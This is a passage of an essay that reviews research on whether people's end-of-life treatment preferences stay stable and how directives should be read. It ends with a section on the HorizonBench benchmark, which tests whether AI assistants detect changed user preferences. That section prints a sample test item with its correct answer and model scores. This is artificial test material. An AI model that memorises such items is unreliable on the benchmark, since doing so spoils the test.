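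Patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move toward valuing quality of life over length of life, and depressed patients were more likely to change their goals. Distressed patients were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, some coming to prefer home and others an institution.

Patients' understanding of their prognosis was one of the more consistent factors in whether their preferences changed. In three of the four studies that tested it, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. In one of the three, by Jabbarian and colleagues, 14 of the 48 patients who did not describe themselves as terminally ill switched within a month, compared with six of the 48 who did.

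A preference counts as unstable whatever made it change, but the cause affects how much reason doctors have to trust the newer answer. If a woman stops asking for aggressive treatment because she has learned that her cancer is incurable, she is now better informed, and her doctors should follow her new wish. If she stops asking because she has become depressed, they might treat the depression and ask again.

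Auriemma and colleagues' review found that people who had planned ahead had more stable preferences, but Murali and colleagues' review found no clear effect. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die, and in another a plan made no difference. Three trials found that planning sessions held during the study did not significantly affect how often patients changed their preferences. People who already have firm views may be more likely to write them down, which would explain Auriemma and colleagues' finding even if planning itself does not make preferences more stable.

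### Why the reviews differ

Murali and colleagues included only seriously ill patients, which may partly explain the difference. Illness alone can't explain it, though, because Auriemma and colleagues found that seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than healthier older people.

Patients may be more likely to change their treatment goals when they are close to death. In *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* (Stegmann, Brandenbarg and colleagues, 2020), 29 Dutch patients scored four goals from 0 to 100: extending life, staying independent, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. Of the 14 patients who died within a year of their last interview, 12 changed their goals during the study, compared with 4 of the other 15. One man raised his score for extending life from 30 to 80. He felt well and wanted to live as long as his mother, who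 had just turned 102. The study was small, though, and its threshold for change was low, since moving any one score by 20 points between interviews was enough.

The reviews also summarize their studies with different cutoffs. A study in which 40% of patients changed their preferences would not be among Auriemma and colleagues' 17 stable studies or among the 10 in which Murali and colleagues found that most patients changed. So the headline results conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues also used the highest estimate when a study gave several for how many patients changed.

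The number of assessments probably explains a good deal of the variation in how many patients changed their preferences. Murali and colleagues say that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart. In their review, 12 of the 25 studies had more than two, and some had as many as seven. Among the 15 good-quality studies, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed (coefficient 0.07, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12).

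*Impossible choices*, an article by Tao, Walsh and Walker for intensive care doctors, describes this result as "The more clinicians checked on patient goals, the more patients changed them." This wording suggests that asking causes the change, and sometimes it may, since a conversation about dying can make a person think again. But researchers who ask more often will also detect more of the changes that would have happened anyway.

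### The arithmetic of repeated assessment

Suppose that, each time researchers reassess a patient, there is a 10% chance that she gives a different answer from last time. With two assessments, she has one opportunity to change, so 10% of such patients will count as unstable. With seven assessments, she has six opportunities. The chance that she never changes is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or 0.53, so 47% of patients will count as unstable. In general, if the chance of a new change is *p* and there are *n* assessments:

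Share who change at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

In this example, patients in the study with seven assessments are no more changeable than those in the study with two. The five extra assessments add 37 percentage points, or about 7 points each, which is close to what Murali and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because their 15 studies differed in many other ways. Still, the example shows that the number of assessments alone could produce a pattern like theirs.

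Mistakes accumulate in the same way. Patients whose preferences never change might still give the wrong answer 5% of the time because they misread the question or are too tired to think about it.

| Number of assessments | Patients with a 10% chance of a new change each time: share who change at least once | Patients who never change but make 5% errors: share who appear to change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
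| 3 | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 27% | 19% |
| 7 | 47% | 30% |

Researchers could not tell these groups apart with only two assessments, and with seven, nearly a third of the patients whose preferences never changed would appear to have changed their minds.

The 10% example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to change. If instead four-fifths of patients never change and the rest have a 50% chance of changing each time, 10% will still have changed by the second assessment, but only about 20% by the seventh. Most directives would then be sound, and a doctor's task would be to find the patients whose preferences keep changing, whereas if everyone were equally likely to change, every directive would be somewhat unreliable.

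*Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 64% of 200 patients in Singapore, interviewed every four months for up to two years, changed the type of care they preferred at least once. If every patient had completed all seven possible interviews, a 16% chance of change between one interview and the next would produce that figure. Some patients had only two interviews, so the actual chance was probably higher, but it could still be far below 64%.

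### Lasting change and fluctuation

A doctor with an old directive needs to know whether it matches what the patient last wanted. If the patient changed her mind in March and changed it back in June, her January directive is still accurate, although a study would count her preferences as unstable.

Comparing people's first and last answers can help separate lasting change from fluctuation. If preferences drift, the two answers should differ more often as the interval grows, but if people only waver around a fixed view or make occasional mistakes, the rate of disagreement should stay about the same. Studies with two widely spaced assessments have tended to find a lot of agreement, as in Granada after 18 months and in the American survey after six years. This suggests that much of the instability in studies that question people frequently is back-and-forth movement. The comparison is imperfect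 because most people in those two studies were not close to death.

Murali and colleagues' analysis also suggests that lasting change is not the main cause of these shifts. If it were, longer studies should find more change, but neither the length of follow-up nor the time between assessments had a statistically significant effect, while the number of assessments did. With only 15 studies, though, they could easily have missed an effect of time, and they call these results exploratory.

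The clearest evidence of fluctuation comes from a Canadian study of the will to live, which is related to treatment preferences but not the same thing. In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999), 168 cancer patients in palliative care rated their will to live twice a day by marking a 100-millimeter line. Typical changes were small, with a median under 10 millimeters whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimeters over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance changed over time.

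On most days these patients' will to live was about the same as before, but at some point it changed a great deal. A study that counts any change includes these shifts, so a single bad night is enough to classify a patient as unstable. Such nights still matter if a doctor happens to ask about resuscitation during one of them. A wish to die that lasts only as long as an attack of breathlessness is a poor basis for an irreversible decision, whether the patient expresses it in person or writes it in a directive.

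Some patients go back and forth over longer periods. One patient in a study by Jabbarian and colleagues preferred comfort at the first interview, longer life a month later, comfort the month after that, and longer life at the last interview. It is hard to say which of these answers a directive should have recorded.

Other changes seem to last. *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*, a 2024 study also led by Auriemma, examined the hospital records of patients at high risk of dying. Among 77 patients whose records described more than one discussion of goals, 66 later had a different goal, which for 49 was comfort. The total overstates how many people changed their minds, because 16 patients moved from an unclear goal to a clear one. But most of the others moved toward comfort, and random error would not explain that pattern.

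Even a lasting change in what a patient asks for does not necessarily mean that her values have changed. Tao, Walsh and Walker describe JD, a 79-year-old woman with lung disease and cancer. She wanted to breathe comfortably, live seven more weeks to reach her 80th birthday, write two more chapters of her book and die at home. As her breathing failed, comfort became her most important goal, partly because the others had become impossible, though she may have valued the book as much as ever. In a directive, she could have allowed for this change better by explaining why she wanted treatment than by simply requesting a ventilator.

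### What this means for advance care planning

Some doctors think shifting preferences undermine the practice of deciding ahead. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argue that planning has failed to improve care at the end of life. They cite five large trials, one with 12,479 nursing home residents, that found no meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or whether their care matched their goals. In their view, planning works only if patients know what they would want in situations they have not faced, their preferences do not change, and someone finds the document and follows it. They would rather people appoint a trusted decision-maker and clinicians focus on the decisions that patients and families actually face.

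The trials are strong evidence against expecting much from planning programs, but they don't show that the programs fail because preferences change. Even if patients' wishes never changed, a program would fail if nobody read the forms. Directives can also be lost, vague or ignored, so their failure to affect care is weak evidence about whether doctors should follow a clear directive they have in front of them.

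van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, defend directives against the charge that preferences are too unstable. For six years they surveyed thousands of Dutch people who had directives, recruiting them through a right-to-die society and a Christian patients' association. Every 18 months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement whether their wishes had changed. Each time, about 97% or 98% answered that their wishes were the same or had grown stronger.

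These figures are much higher than in other studies, probably in part because the researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of comparing their answers over time. People can be wrong about this, and Robinson and colleagues point out that false memories of earlier preferences are "surprisingly common". Members of a right-to-die society are also likely to have stronger views than most patients. In each 18-month period, between 6% and 10% of members altered their directive or wrote a new one. Some may have been keeping their paperwork current, but others may have changed their wishes more than they realized.

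Readers can also interpret the same result differently. Murali and colleagues mention a study of heart failure patients, assessed twice over six years, in which fewer than a quarter changed their goals. A more recent review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, cites the same study as evidence of "considerable shifts in preferences over time". Whether a quarter is a lot depends on the decision, since that error rate would be tolerable for choosing a patient's room but worrying for withholding treatment that would save her life.

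Many people favor a position between abandoning directives and treating them as final. In *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, Sudore and Fried (2010) argued that planning should prepare patients and their decision-makers to make choices when the time comes, rather than settle everything beforehand. Murali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In the Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism*, James Robinson, who coordinates planning for a Texas medical group, opposes ending advance care planning and wants to refine and expand it.

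Preparing for decisions in the moment is good advice for patients who can still take part when the time comes. It offers less to someone who loses capacity suddenly, because others must then decide for her, and her old wishes may be the best evidence they have. Jabbarian and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how good that evidence is. A doctor who relied on a patient's answer from a month earlier would have been right about 81% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing. However, that interval was only a month, and many directives are years old.

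Doctors therefore have good reason to ask patients again while they can still answer, especially after a hospital stay, a bereavement or new information about the prognosis. But the fact that people sometimes change their minds is not enough reason to disregard a clear directive. If preferences shift in both directions, as they did in Singapore, doctors can't infer what a patient would want instead just because she might have changed her mind.

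### The missing evidence on dementia

Few of these studies followed people into dementia, the main focus of the philosophical debate. None of the 25 studies in Murali and colleagues' review was devoted to dementia. Jabbarian and colleagues excluded patients with severe cognitive impairment. Chochinov and colleagues required a score of at least 21 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, according to *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), a commentary on their study. Robinson and colleagues found only two studies that specifically recruited people over 80, an age at which dementia is common.

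Researchers who do include people with dementia often study them only once, early in the illness. For example, Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, interviewed 60 people with early dementia who still had capacity, and the relatives who cared for them. They tested whether the relatives knew what treatment the patients would want, but did not follow the patients to see whether their preferences changed.

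*Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports a study in which 50 older adults without dementia judged whether they would want to live or die in various conditions, including being unable to reason or remember. When they answered again 5 to 16 months later, their judgments were only moderately stable. This suggests that some people who write a directive about dementia would write a different one a year later, even before they had any symptoms. But it doesn't show how they would feel about their lives once they had dementia.

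As dementia advances, even frequent interviews also stop being a reliable way to measure whether a preference has changed, because the patient must understand the same question each time. If a woman can no longer follow a question about ventilators, her response is not a new answer to it. Researchers could instead record whether she seems content, accepts food or pulls away from a needle, but they would then have to decide whether such behavior amounts to a change of mind, the question that divided the courts and philosophers over Mrs. W and Mrs. Cornel.

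Researchers could study the earlier stages of dementia by enrolling people at diagnosis, asking about treatment every few months for as long as they could answer, and recording their reasons each time. This would show how often people revise their wishes while they have capacity, and whether the dread that many express at diagnosis fades as they get used to the illness. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, which draws on interviews with people with dementia and their families, gives some reason to do such a study. Frightening images of dementia often influenced what people wanted for the future, and several described their future selves as helpless and insignificant. Relatives often found it hard to decide whether to follow the plan or the person's present wishes.

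## Whether people can foresee their later wishes, and how strictly they want to be held to them

People who refuse treatment in advance because they dread dementia are partly predicting how they would feel living with it. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and they have found that people often do it badly when they imagine being ill. Stable preferences don't rule out this mistake. A woman could give the same answer about treatment every year until she lost capacity and still be wrong about what her life would then be like.

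### How healthy people imagine an illness

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance asked people to rate quality of life on dialysis from 0 to 1. Patients on dialysis rated their own lives 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Healthy people may overlook adaptation, in which patients get used to an illness and come to feel better than they did at first. But the patients might also have hidden how bad they felt, or forgotten their bad days.

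Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested these explanations by recording people's moods as they happened. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure who had dialysis three times a week, for about three hours each time, and matched each with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, and they then rated how they felt from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).

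The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy participants expected that, if they had been on dialysis for at least a year, they would feel worse than the patients did. The patients' estimates of their own typical mood were close to what the computers recorded, so they weren't exaggerating.

A man who refuses dialysis in advance because he expects to be miserable may therefore be making a mistake he could avoid by talking to a few patients. The result is harder to apply to dementia, because Riis and colleagues excluded people with dementia, and because patients on dialysis can still work, read and remember why the treatment is worth the trouble.

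### Projection bias

People also tend to assume they will want later what they want now, even if their health, emotions or understanding of their prognosis changes. Murali and colleagues call this projection bias and think it helps explain why recorded preferences go out of date. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* describes an experiment in which volunteers all named a price for enduring the same pain a week later. Those who had just felt a sample of the pain asked for more money than those who had felt it a week earlier or not at all.

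In *Context changes choices*, Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues (2006) asked 88 older adults about life-sustaining treatment before a hospital stay, soon after it and again some months later. People wanted less treatment soon after the stay than before it, but months later their answers had mostly returned to where they started. A doctor who asks only at discharge could therefore record a wish that will not last. Asking then is still worthwhile, as long as someone asks again once the patient has recovered.

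Serious illness can also make people want more treatment. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked people whether they would accept a grueling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. About 42% of cancer patients said they would, compared with 10% of matched healthy people. One interpretation is that healthy people fail to foresee how much they will value three more months when they have little time left.

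But the patients' answers may not be more reliable just because they came later. *Hot-cold empathy gap*, a reference entry on the tendency to underestimate how much states such as pain or anger affect one's choices, warns that cancer patients may choose badly if they must decide right after their diagnosis. A frightened patient may be as bad at imagining being calm as a calm person is at imagining being afraid. Projection bias is therefore a reason to distrust any single answer, whether from the earlier or the later self, and to look for wishes that a person expresses in more than one state of mind.

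### Whether adapted patients have only lowered their standards

Someone defending an old directive might reply that patients who say they are content have merely lowered their standards. This could mean that they use the rating scale differently, so that 70 out of 100 now means "good for someone in my condition," or that they now value different things.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) tested the first possibility in *Are They Really That Happy?*. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate life with 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The conditions included dandruff, a bad marriage, a colostomy and paralysis from the neck down. If patients simply used the scale more generously, they would rate every condition higher, and their own disease would keep the same rank.

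Patients ranked their own disease higher among the 25 conditions than healthy people did, and they didn't rate the list as a whole more generously. The difference in ratings was clear for diabetes but modest for lung disease. So patients seem to see their own condition differently, rather than just describing it differently.

The test does not rule out a change in values, and Lacey and colleagues did not intend it to. They describe a woman who adapts to a disability by caring less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits. They count this as real adaptation because she may truly have become happier. A defender of her earlier self can accept that she is happier and still object that she now judges her life by standards she would once have rejected.

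According to The Psychologist, the patients studied by Riis and colleagues thought their mood would have been much better if they had never been ill, though the healthy group was hardly happier than they were. They may have been as bad as healthy people at predicting their mood in a different life. Or they may have used a question about mood to express a sense that illness had deprived them of things they valued for other reasons, such as travel or a career. If illness does take such things away, a good mood doesn't show that a patient has lost nothing of value.

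How much a patient's contentment counts against her directive therefore still depends on whether she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. Lacey and colleagues' method would not work for patients like Margo, because someone with advanced dementia could not compare 25 conditions. Margo's contentment may come from adaptation or from forgetting what she has lost. It is real either way, and anyone who gives weight to her present experience has the same reason to protect it.

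### Whether people notice that they have changed their minds

People can correct a directive only if they notice that it no longer matches their views. Yet doctors and courts usually assume that a person who changes her mind will revise her directive, so a document that has gone unchanged for fifteen years looks like evidence of continued agreement.

Gready, Ditto and colleagues (2000), in *Actual and perceived stability of preferences for life-sustaining treatment*, compared older people's answers over time with their beliefs about whether those answers had changed. People whose answers had changed were often unaware of it. In *False memories for end-of-life decisions*, Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) asked 401 people over 65 which treatments they would want if they became seriously ill. A year later, they asked again, and also asked people to recall their first answers. When people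 had changed their minds, they wrongly remembered their first answer as matching their new one about 75% of the time.

A woman who has come to want resuscitation, and believes she always did, has no reason to look for the form on which she refused it. That she never revised it is therefore weak evidence that she still agrees with it. Her family may not notice the change either, and her husband may sincerely but wrongly tell the doctor that she has always felt this way. Sharman and colleagues also questioned the people who would make decisions for the participants. When a participant's wishes had changed, these relatives misremembered the earlier wishes about 86% of the time.

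The assumption is more reasonable for some people than for others. A person can more easily forget her answers to a researcher's questions than a refusal of blood that she signed for religious reasons, discussed with her family and carries in her purse. The law also needs a rule for documents nobody has revoked, and treating them all as expired would override the wishes of people who meant what they wrote.

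A better safeguard is to show people the document and ask whether they still agree, since this doesn't depend on their remembering what it says. Robinson and colleagues note that experts recommend regular review, but the evidence does not establish how often it should happen or which patients should come first. Sharman and colleagues' results suggest that a review should start from the old text, because many people whose wishes have changed will say no if a doctor only asks "has anything changed?"

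### How much leeway people want to give

If people can't foresee what they will want, they might not want their directives followed strictly. Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 competent dialysis patients for *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?* They asked whether the patients would want dialysis continued or stopped if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway a doctor and a surrogate should have to override that choice if they thought it was in the patient's best interests.

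Of the patients, 39% would give others no leeway to depart from their instructions, 19% would give a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway. So 61% would allow at least some departure, in a situation much like the one that Dworkin and his critics discuss.

In later studies, an even smaller share of patients wanted their wishes followed strictly. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analyzed interviews from two large American hospital projects. Most patients in both wanted their family and doctor to decide about resuscitation if they lost capacity, rather than follow the patient's own stated preference. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, found the same preference among 77% of 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data came from one of the same projects and so don't independently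 confirm the result.

The psychologists Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, interviewed 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and the people they had chosen to decide for them. (This is not the Hawkins who described Rupina.) Very few wanted to record specific treatment choices and have others follow them without exception. Most preferred to state general values and goals, either alone or with specific choices. Miyata, Shiraishi and Kai (2006), in *Survey of the general public's attitudes toward advance directives in Japan*, got similar answers from 418 people aged 40 to 65 in Tokyo.

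| Study | People asked | Share who wanted strict adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 150 dialysis patients | 39% would give no leeway |
| Puchalski and colleagues | 513 older hospital patients | 29% wanted their own preference followed |
| Puchalski and colleagues | 646 seriously ill hospital patients | 22% wanted their own preference followed |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 337 older outpatients and their surrogates | 9% would give no leeway |
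| Miyata and colleagues | 418 adults in Tokyo | 5% wanted their wishes "strictly observed" |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the range. Puchalski and colleagues' patients had to choose between their own preference and other people's decision. Miyata and colleagues offered a middle option, and 58% of their respondents took it, asking their decision-maker to respect their wishes "as much as possible." Another 33% wanted their wishes used only as a reference. People who reject strict adherence therefore don't necessarily want others to treat their directives lightly.

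### Why the author's wish for leeway matters

People can write directives that let others depart from their instructions, though philosophers usually discuss directives as if all of them had to be strictly followed. In Dworkin's imagined case, Margo's directive doesn't let her doctors reconsider if she turns out to be happy. But suppose a woman writes that she does not want antibiotics if she has dementia, and adds that her daughter may decide otherwise if her mother seems to be enjoying life. If the daughter then agrees to antibiotics, she isn't overriding her mother's decision, because she is using a power her mother gave her.

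Dworkin would not object that the arrangement violates the mother's autonomy, because deciding how strictly to bind herself is also a way of directing her own life. Dresser could accept it because it lets the daughter weigh her mother's present interests. They would still disagree about a patient who had allowed no leeway, as 39% of the patients in Sehgal and colleagues' study would. The dispute over whether an earlier self may bind a later one matters less for patients who allowed leeway, because they did not try to bind their later selves.

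The wish for leeway may also rest on a poor forecast. A woman might trust her daughter's judgment today without foreseeing that they will fall out, or that caring for her will exhaust her daughter. But she can give her daughter leeway without claiming to know what she herself will want later, so giving it is a sensible response to the evidence on forecasting.

If a directive doesn't mention leeway, doctors have to guess. The surveys support presuming at least a little, but enough of Sehgal and colleagues' patients wanted none that this would sometimes be wrong. It would be better for doctors to ask. Sudore and Fried suggest asking patients whether their relatives may depart from their past statements, and whether there are any decisions they would never want a relative to change. The second question protects people like the Jehovah's Witness, who might let his wife decide about everything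 except blood transfusions.

Leeway can help relatives too. Sudore and Fried report that relatives feel guilty when they can't honor a patient's wish to die at home, usually because they can't provide enough care to relieve the patient's suffering. If the patient had told them that dying elsewhere would be all right, they would have less reason to feel they had broken a promise.

Directives that would let a contented person die of a curable illness may also be unusual. Miyata and colleagues asked a third of their respondents to imagine that they had moderate or severe dementia and then developed another illness. 76% said they would want a low-burden treatment, such as antibiotics, if it had a good chance of extending their survival from about six months to more than two years. Only 30% wanted a high-burden treatment, such as surgery, with the same prospects. These are healthy people's forecasts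 and may be wrong, but they suggest that a general dislike of treatment in dementia is poor evidence that someone would refuse antibiotics.

### Fagerlin and Schneider's case against living wills

The psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the law professor Carl Schneider concluded that living wills had failed. In *Enough* (2004), they argued that a living will can work only if five things happen:

1. People write one.
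2. They decide what treatment they would want if they lost capacity.
3. They state that choice accurately and clearly.
4. The document reaches whoever is making the decision.
5. That person understands it and follows it.

Fagerlin and Schneider thought the evidence was discouraging at every step. Even if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed for only 33% of patients (0.8⁵). Real steps are not independent, since a person who thinks hard about her wishes is also more likely to make sure her family has the form, but a program can still fail badly even if no single step does.

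The forecasting studies concern the second step. The third is difficult even for someone who knows what she wants. Sudore and Fried give the example of a patient with lung cancer who refuses a ventilator in her directive and then has an episode of heart failure that she could recover from with a few days on a ventilator. She may not have meant to refuse it in that situation, but her directive includes no exception for it.

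The German study *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* illustrates the later steps. Of 477 patients who died in intensive care at one university hospital, only 13% had a directive. Clinicians judged that half of those directives did not apply because the patient's condition did not match the one described. Researchers who later reviewed the records thought that 89% of the patients with directives had met the conditions. Directives often use terms such as "terminal" or "irreversible," and doctors can reasonably disagree about when a patient has reached that point.

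Fagerlin and Schneider wanted governments and hospitals to stop promoting living wills, and called for the repeal of the Patient Self-Determination Act, the 1990 federal law that requires hospitals to tell patients about directives. They did not want to abolish living wills, and could imagine recommending one to a patient who faces an imminent and well-understood crisis and has strong, specific wishes. For most people, they recommended a durable power of attorney, which is simpler to write and doesn't require patients to predict their illness.

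Their evidence, like that from the trials of advance care planning, counts more against promoting living wills than against following a clear one that the doctor already has. Better record-keeping could get more of the documents to doctors. The objection to the second step is harder to answer, because better records can't correct a wish that was based on a mistaken understanding of the illness.

### Appointing a decision-maker and recording values

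An appointed decision-maker can adapt instructions to the patient's situation and also consider whether the patient seems to enjoy her life. Many patients will need someone to decide for them. The American Bar Foundation (2019), introducing Susan Shapiro's book on intensive care, reports that seven in ten Americans over 60 who need medical decisions in their final days lack the capacity to make them.

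But relatives are not especially good at knowing what patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients chose treatments in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates tried to guess their choices. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than next of kin chosen by law, and talking about the patient's preferences beforehand did not help. Written directives do not seem to help either, according to an article in *The Psychologist*.

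Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates apparently gained no advantage from knowing the patient, at least in these fairly easy cases.

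Accuracy is not the only test of a surrogate when the patient wants to give him leeway. Someone who tells her husband to do what he thinks best is asking him to use his judgment, not to reproduce her answers to a questionnaire. Shalowitz and colleagues recognize that people may care more about who decides than about the decision itself, and Puchalski and colleagues' results suggest that many do. A 68% success rate, a serious failing in a surrogate who is supposed to carry out instructions, is much less of one when the patient trusted him to use his own judgment.

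Surrogates may also bring their own fears of dementia to the decision. CU Anschutz's *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (2024) describes a national survey about a hypothetical 85-year-old who has lost capacity. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* reports that when the patient was known to prefer life-extending care, 92% of respondents said the patient's spouse should choose it, but only 68% said so if the patient had dementia. These respondents were imagining dementia from the outside, as people do when they write directives, so leaving the decision to a relative can replace one healthy person's forecast of life with dementia with another's.

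Recorded values can guide the decision-maker, but only if they are specific enough. Sudore and Fried warn that a wish to keep one's dignity or be free from pain is too general to settle a choice of treatment. They suggest asking patients which outcomes they most hope for or fear, and asking again as their health changes. A doctor might remind a patient who can no longer leave the house alone that she once said she could not accept this, and ask whether she still thinks so.

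A patient who answers that question corrects her own forecast while she still has capacity. If she later develops dementia, her decision-maker will know what she once feared and how she felt when one of those fears came true. That can't show how she would judge a life with dementia, but it is better evidence than a form she signed when she was well and never reviewed.

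## Whether AI models can tell that a person's wishes have changed

An AI assistant that talks with the same person for months collects preferences and standing instructions. Some of these go out of date, usually without the person saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion. After becoming a chief executive she prefers direct advice, but she doesn't tell the assistant, which has to infer the change from the news about her job.

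An AI assistant can fail a user whose wishes have changed by missing the change and treating her old preference as current. It can also notice the change but give authority to the wrong self, for instance by holding her to a rule she was free to drop, or by dropping a rule she had asked it to enforce. Researchers have built several tests of whether AI models miss changes, but these tests don't show whether a model gives authority to the right self, because their scoring assumes that the newer preference should prevail.

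### How often life events change everyday preferences

Li and colleagues built their test from simulated users. To make these users' preferences change about as often as real people's, they surveyed 160 people about every two weeks for 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect and rated each on a seven-point scale. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same preferences again.

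The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Lowering that cutoff to two points raises the share to 46%, and raising it to four points reduces the share to 7%.

Some of these shifts would probably have happened without the event, since people's ratings also vary from one survey to the next for no particular reason. The researchers could have estimated how many from the events that participants cancelled or postponed, but they left those out of the calculation. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often a stroke or a bereavement changes an older person's wishes about treatment.

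### The HorizonBench test

HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant that averages about the length of a 400-page book. When a life event changes a user's preferences, one conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations sometimes show the new preferences in use. A model reads the history and chooses which of five replies best suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually suits the old preference, so a model relying on outdated information will tend to choose it.

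One question concerns Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants it to listen rather than lecture, and asks for more stories and imagery. Over the next two months her restaurant burns and she wins a national award, among other events. By November, the software that generates the conversations has changed her preferred form of support from stories to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for "a confidence jolt". The replies are:

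- a story about an advocate walking to City Hall, which suits her old preference
- a three-step plan for the debate, which is the correct answer
- a series of reflective questions
- a list of quick tips
- an invitation to breathe and take in how much she has prepared

A friend might reasonably choose the story or the quick tips. The plan counts as correct because the software recorded that preference for her, but a real person who had been through the same events might still want a story. A real assistant could ask her which she wants, but the test does not allow this.

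To check whether people could infer the new preferences, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, and asked them to pick the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended preference for 87% of 60 questions. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, because they did not have to find the relevant conversation. Still, their answers suggest that most, though not all, of the new preferences can reasonably be inferred.

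### Why the scores are so low

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing.

The way the researchers selected questions explains part of this. They gave each candidate question to five models without the conversation history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removed questions whose correct reply looks best to someone who knows nothing about the user. In the remaining questions, the correct reply tends to look worse than the others, so a model that ignores the history and picks the reply with the most general appeal will do worse than chance. If the five models had guessed at random, the researchers would have kept about a third of the candidates (0.8⁵), but they kept only 9.4%. When they also included questions that three or four of the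 five models had missed, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge a real user. Comparing a model's answers about changed and unchanged preferences is more useful, since both kinds of question passed through the same filter. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1% against 27.9%). Most of the models' difficulty was with using a long history, whether or not a preference had changed.

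The models' wrong answers are also weak evidence that they favor a person's old preference. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers were the reply that suited the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. The excess came from questions generated by OpenAI's o3 model, where the figure was 38.2%. For questions from the other two generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

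### Newer models, and the effect of stating the change

Most of those 25 models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues also asked two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about preferences that had changed. They varied what each model read before answering.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
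| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The models could use a stated change in preference but often failed to infer one from an event. Adding one sentence in which the user states her new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were probably not just matching words. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not their main problem.

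GPT-6 Astra answered only about half the questions correctly even when the change was stated, so failing to notice the change cannot explain all its errors. The results for notes are more worrying in practice, because many assistants keep a summary of past conversations instead of rereading them. Both models did worse when working from their notes than from the conversations, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed and why. Like a living will, a note written before anyone knows how it will be used can leave out a detail that later matters.

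### STALE and outdated assumptions

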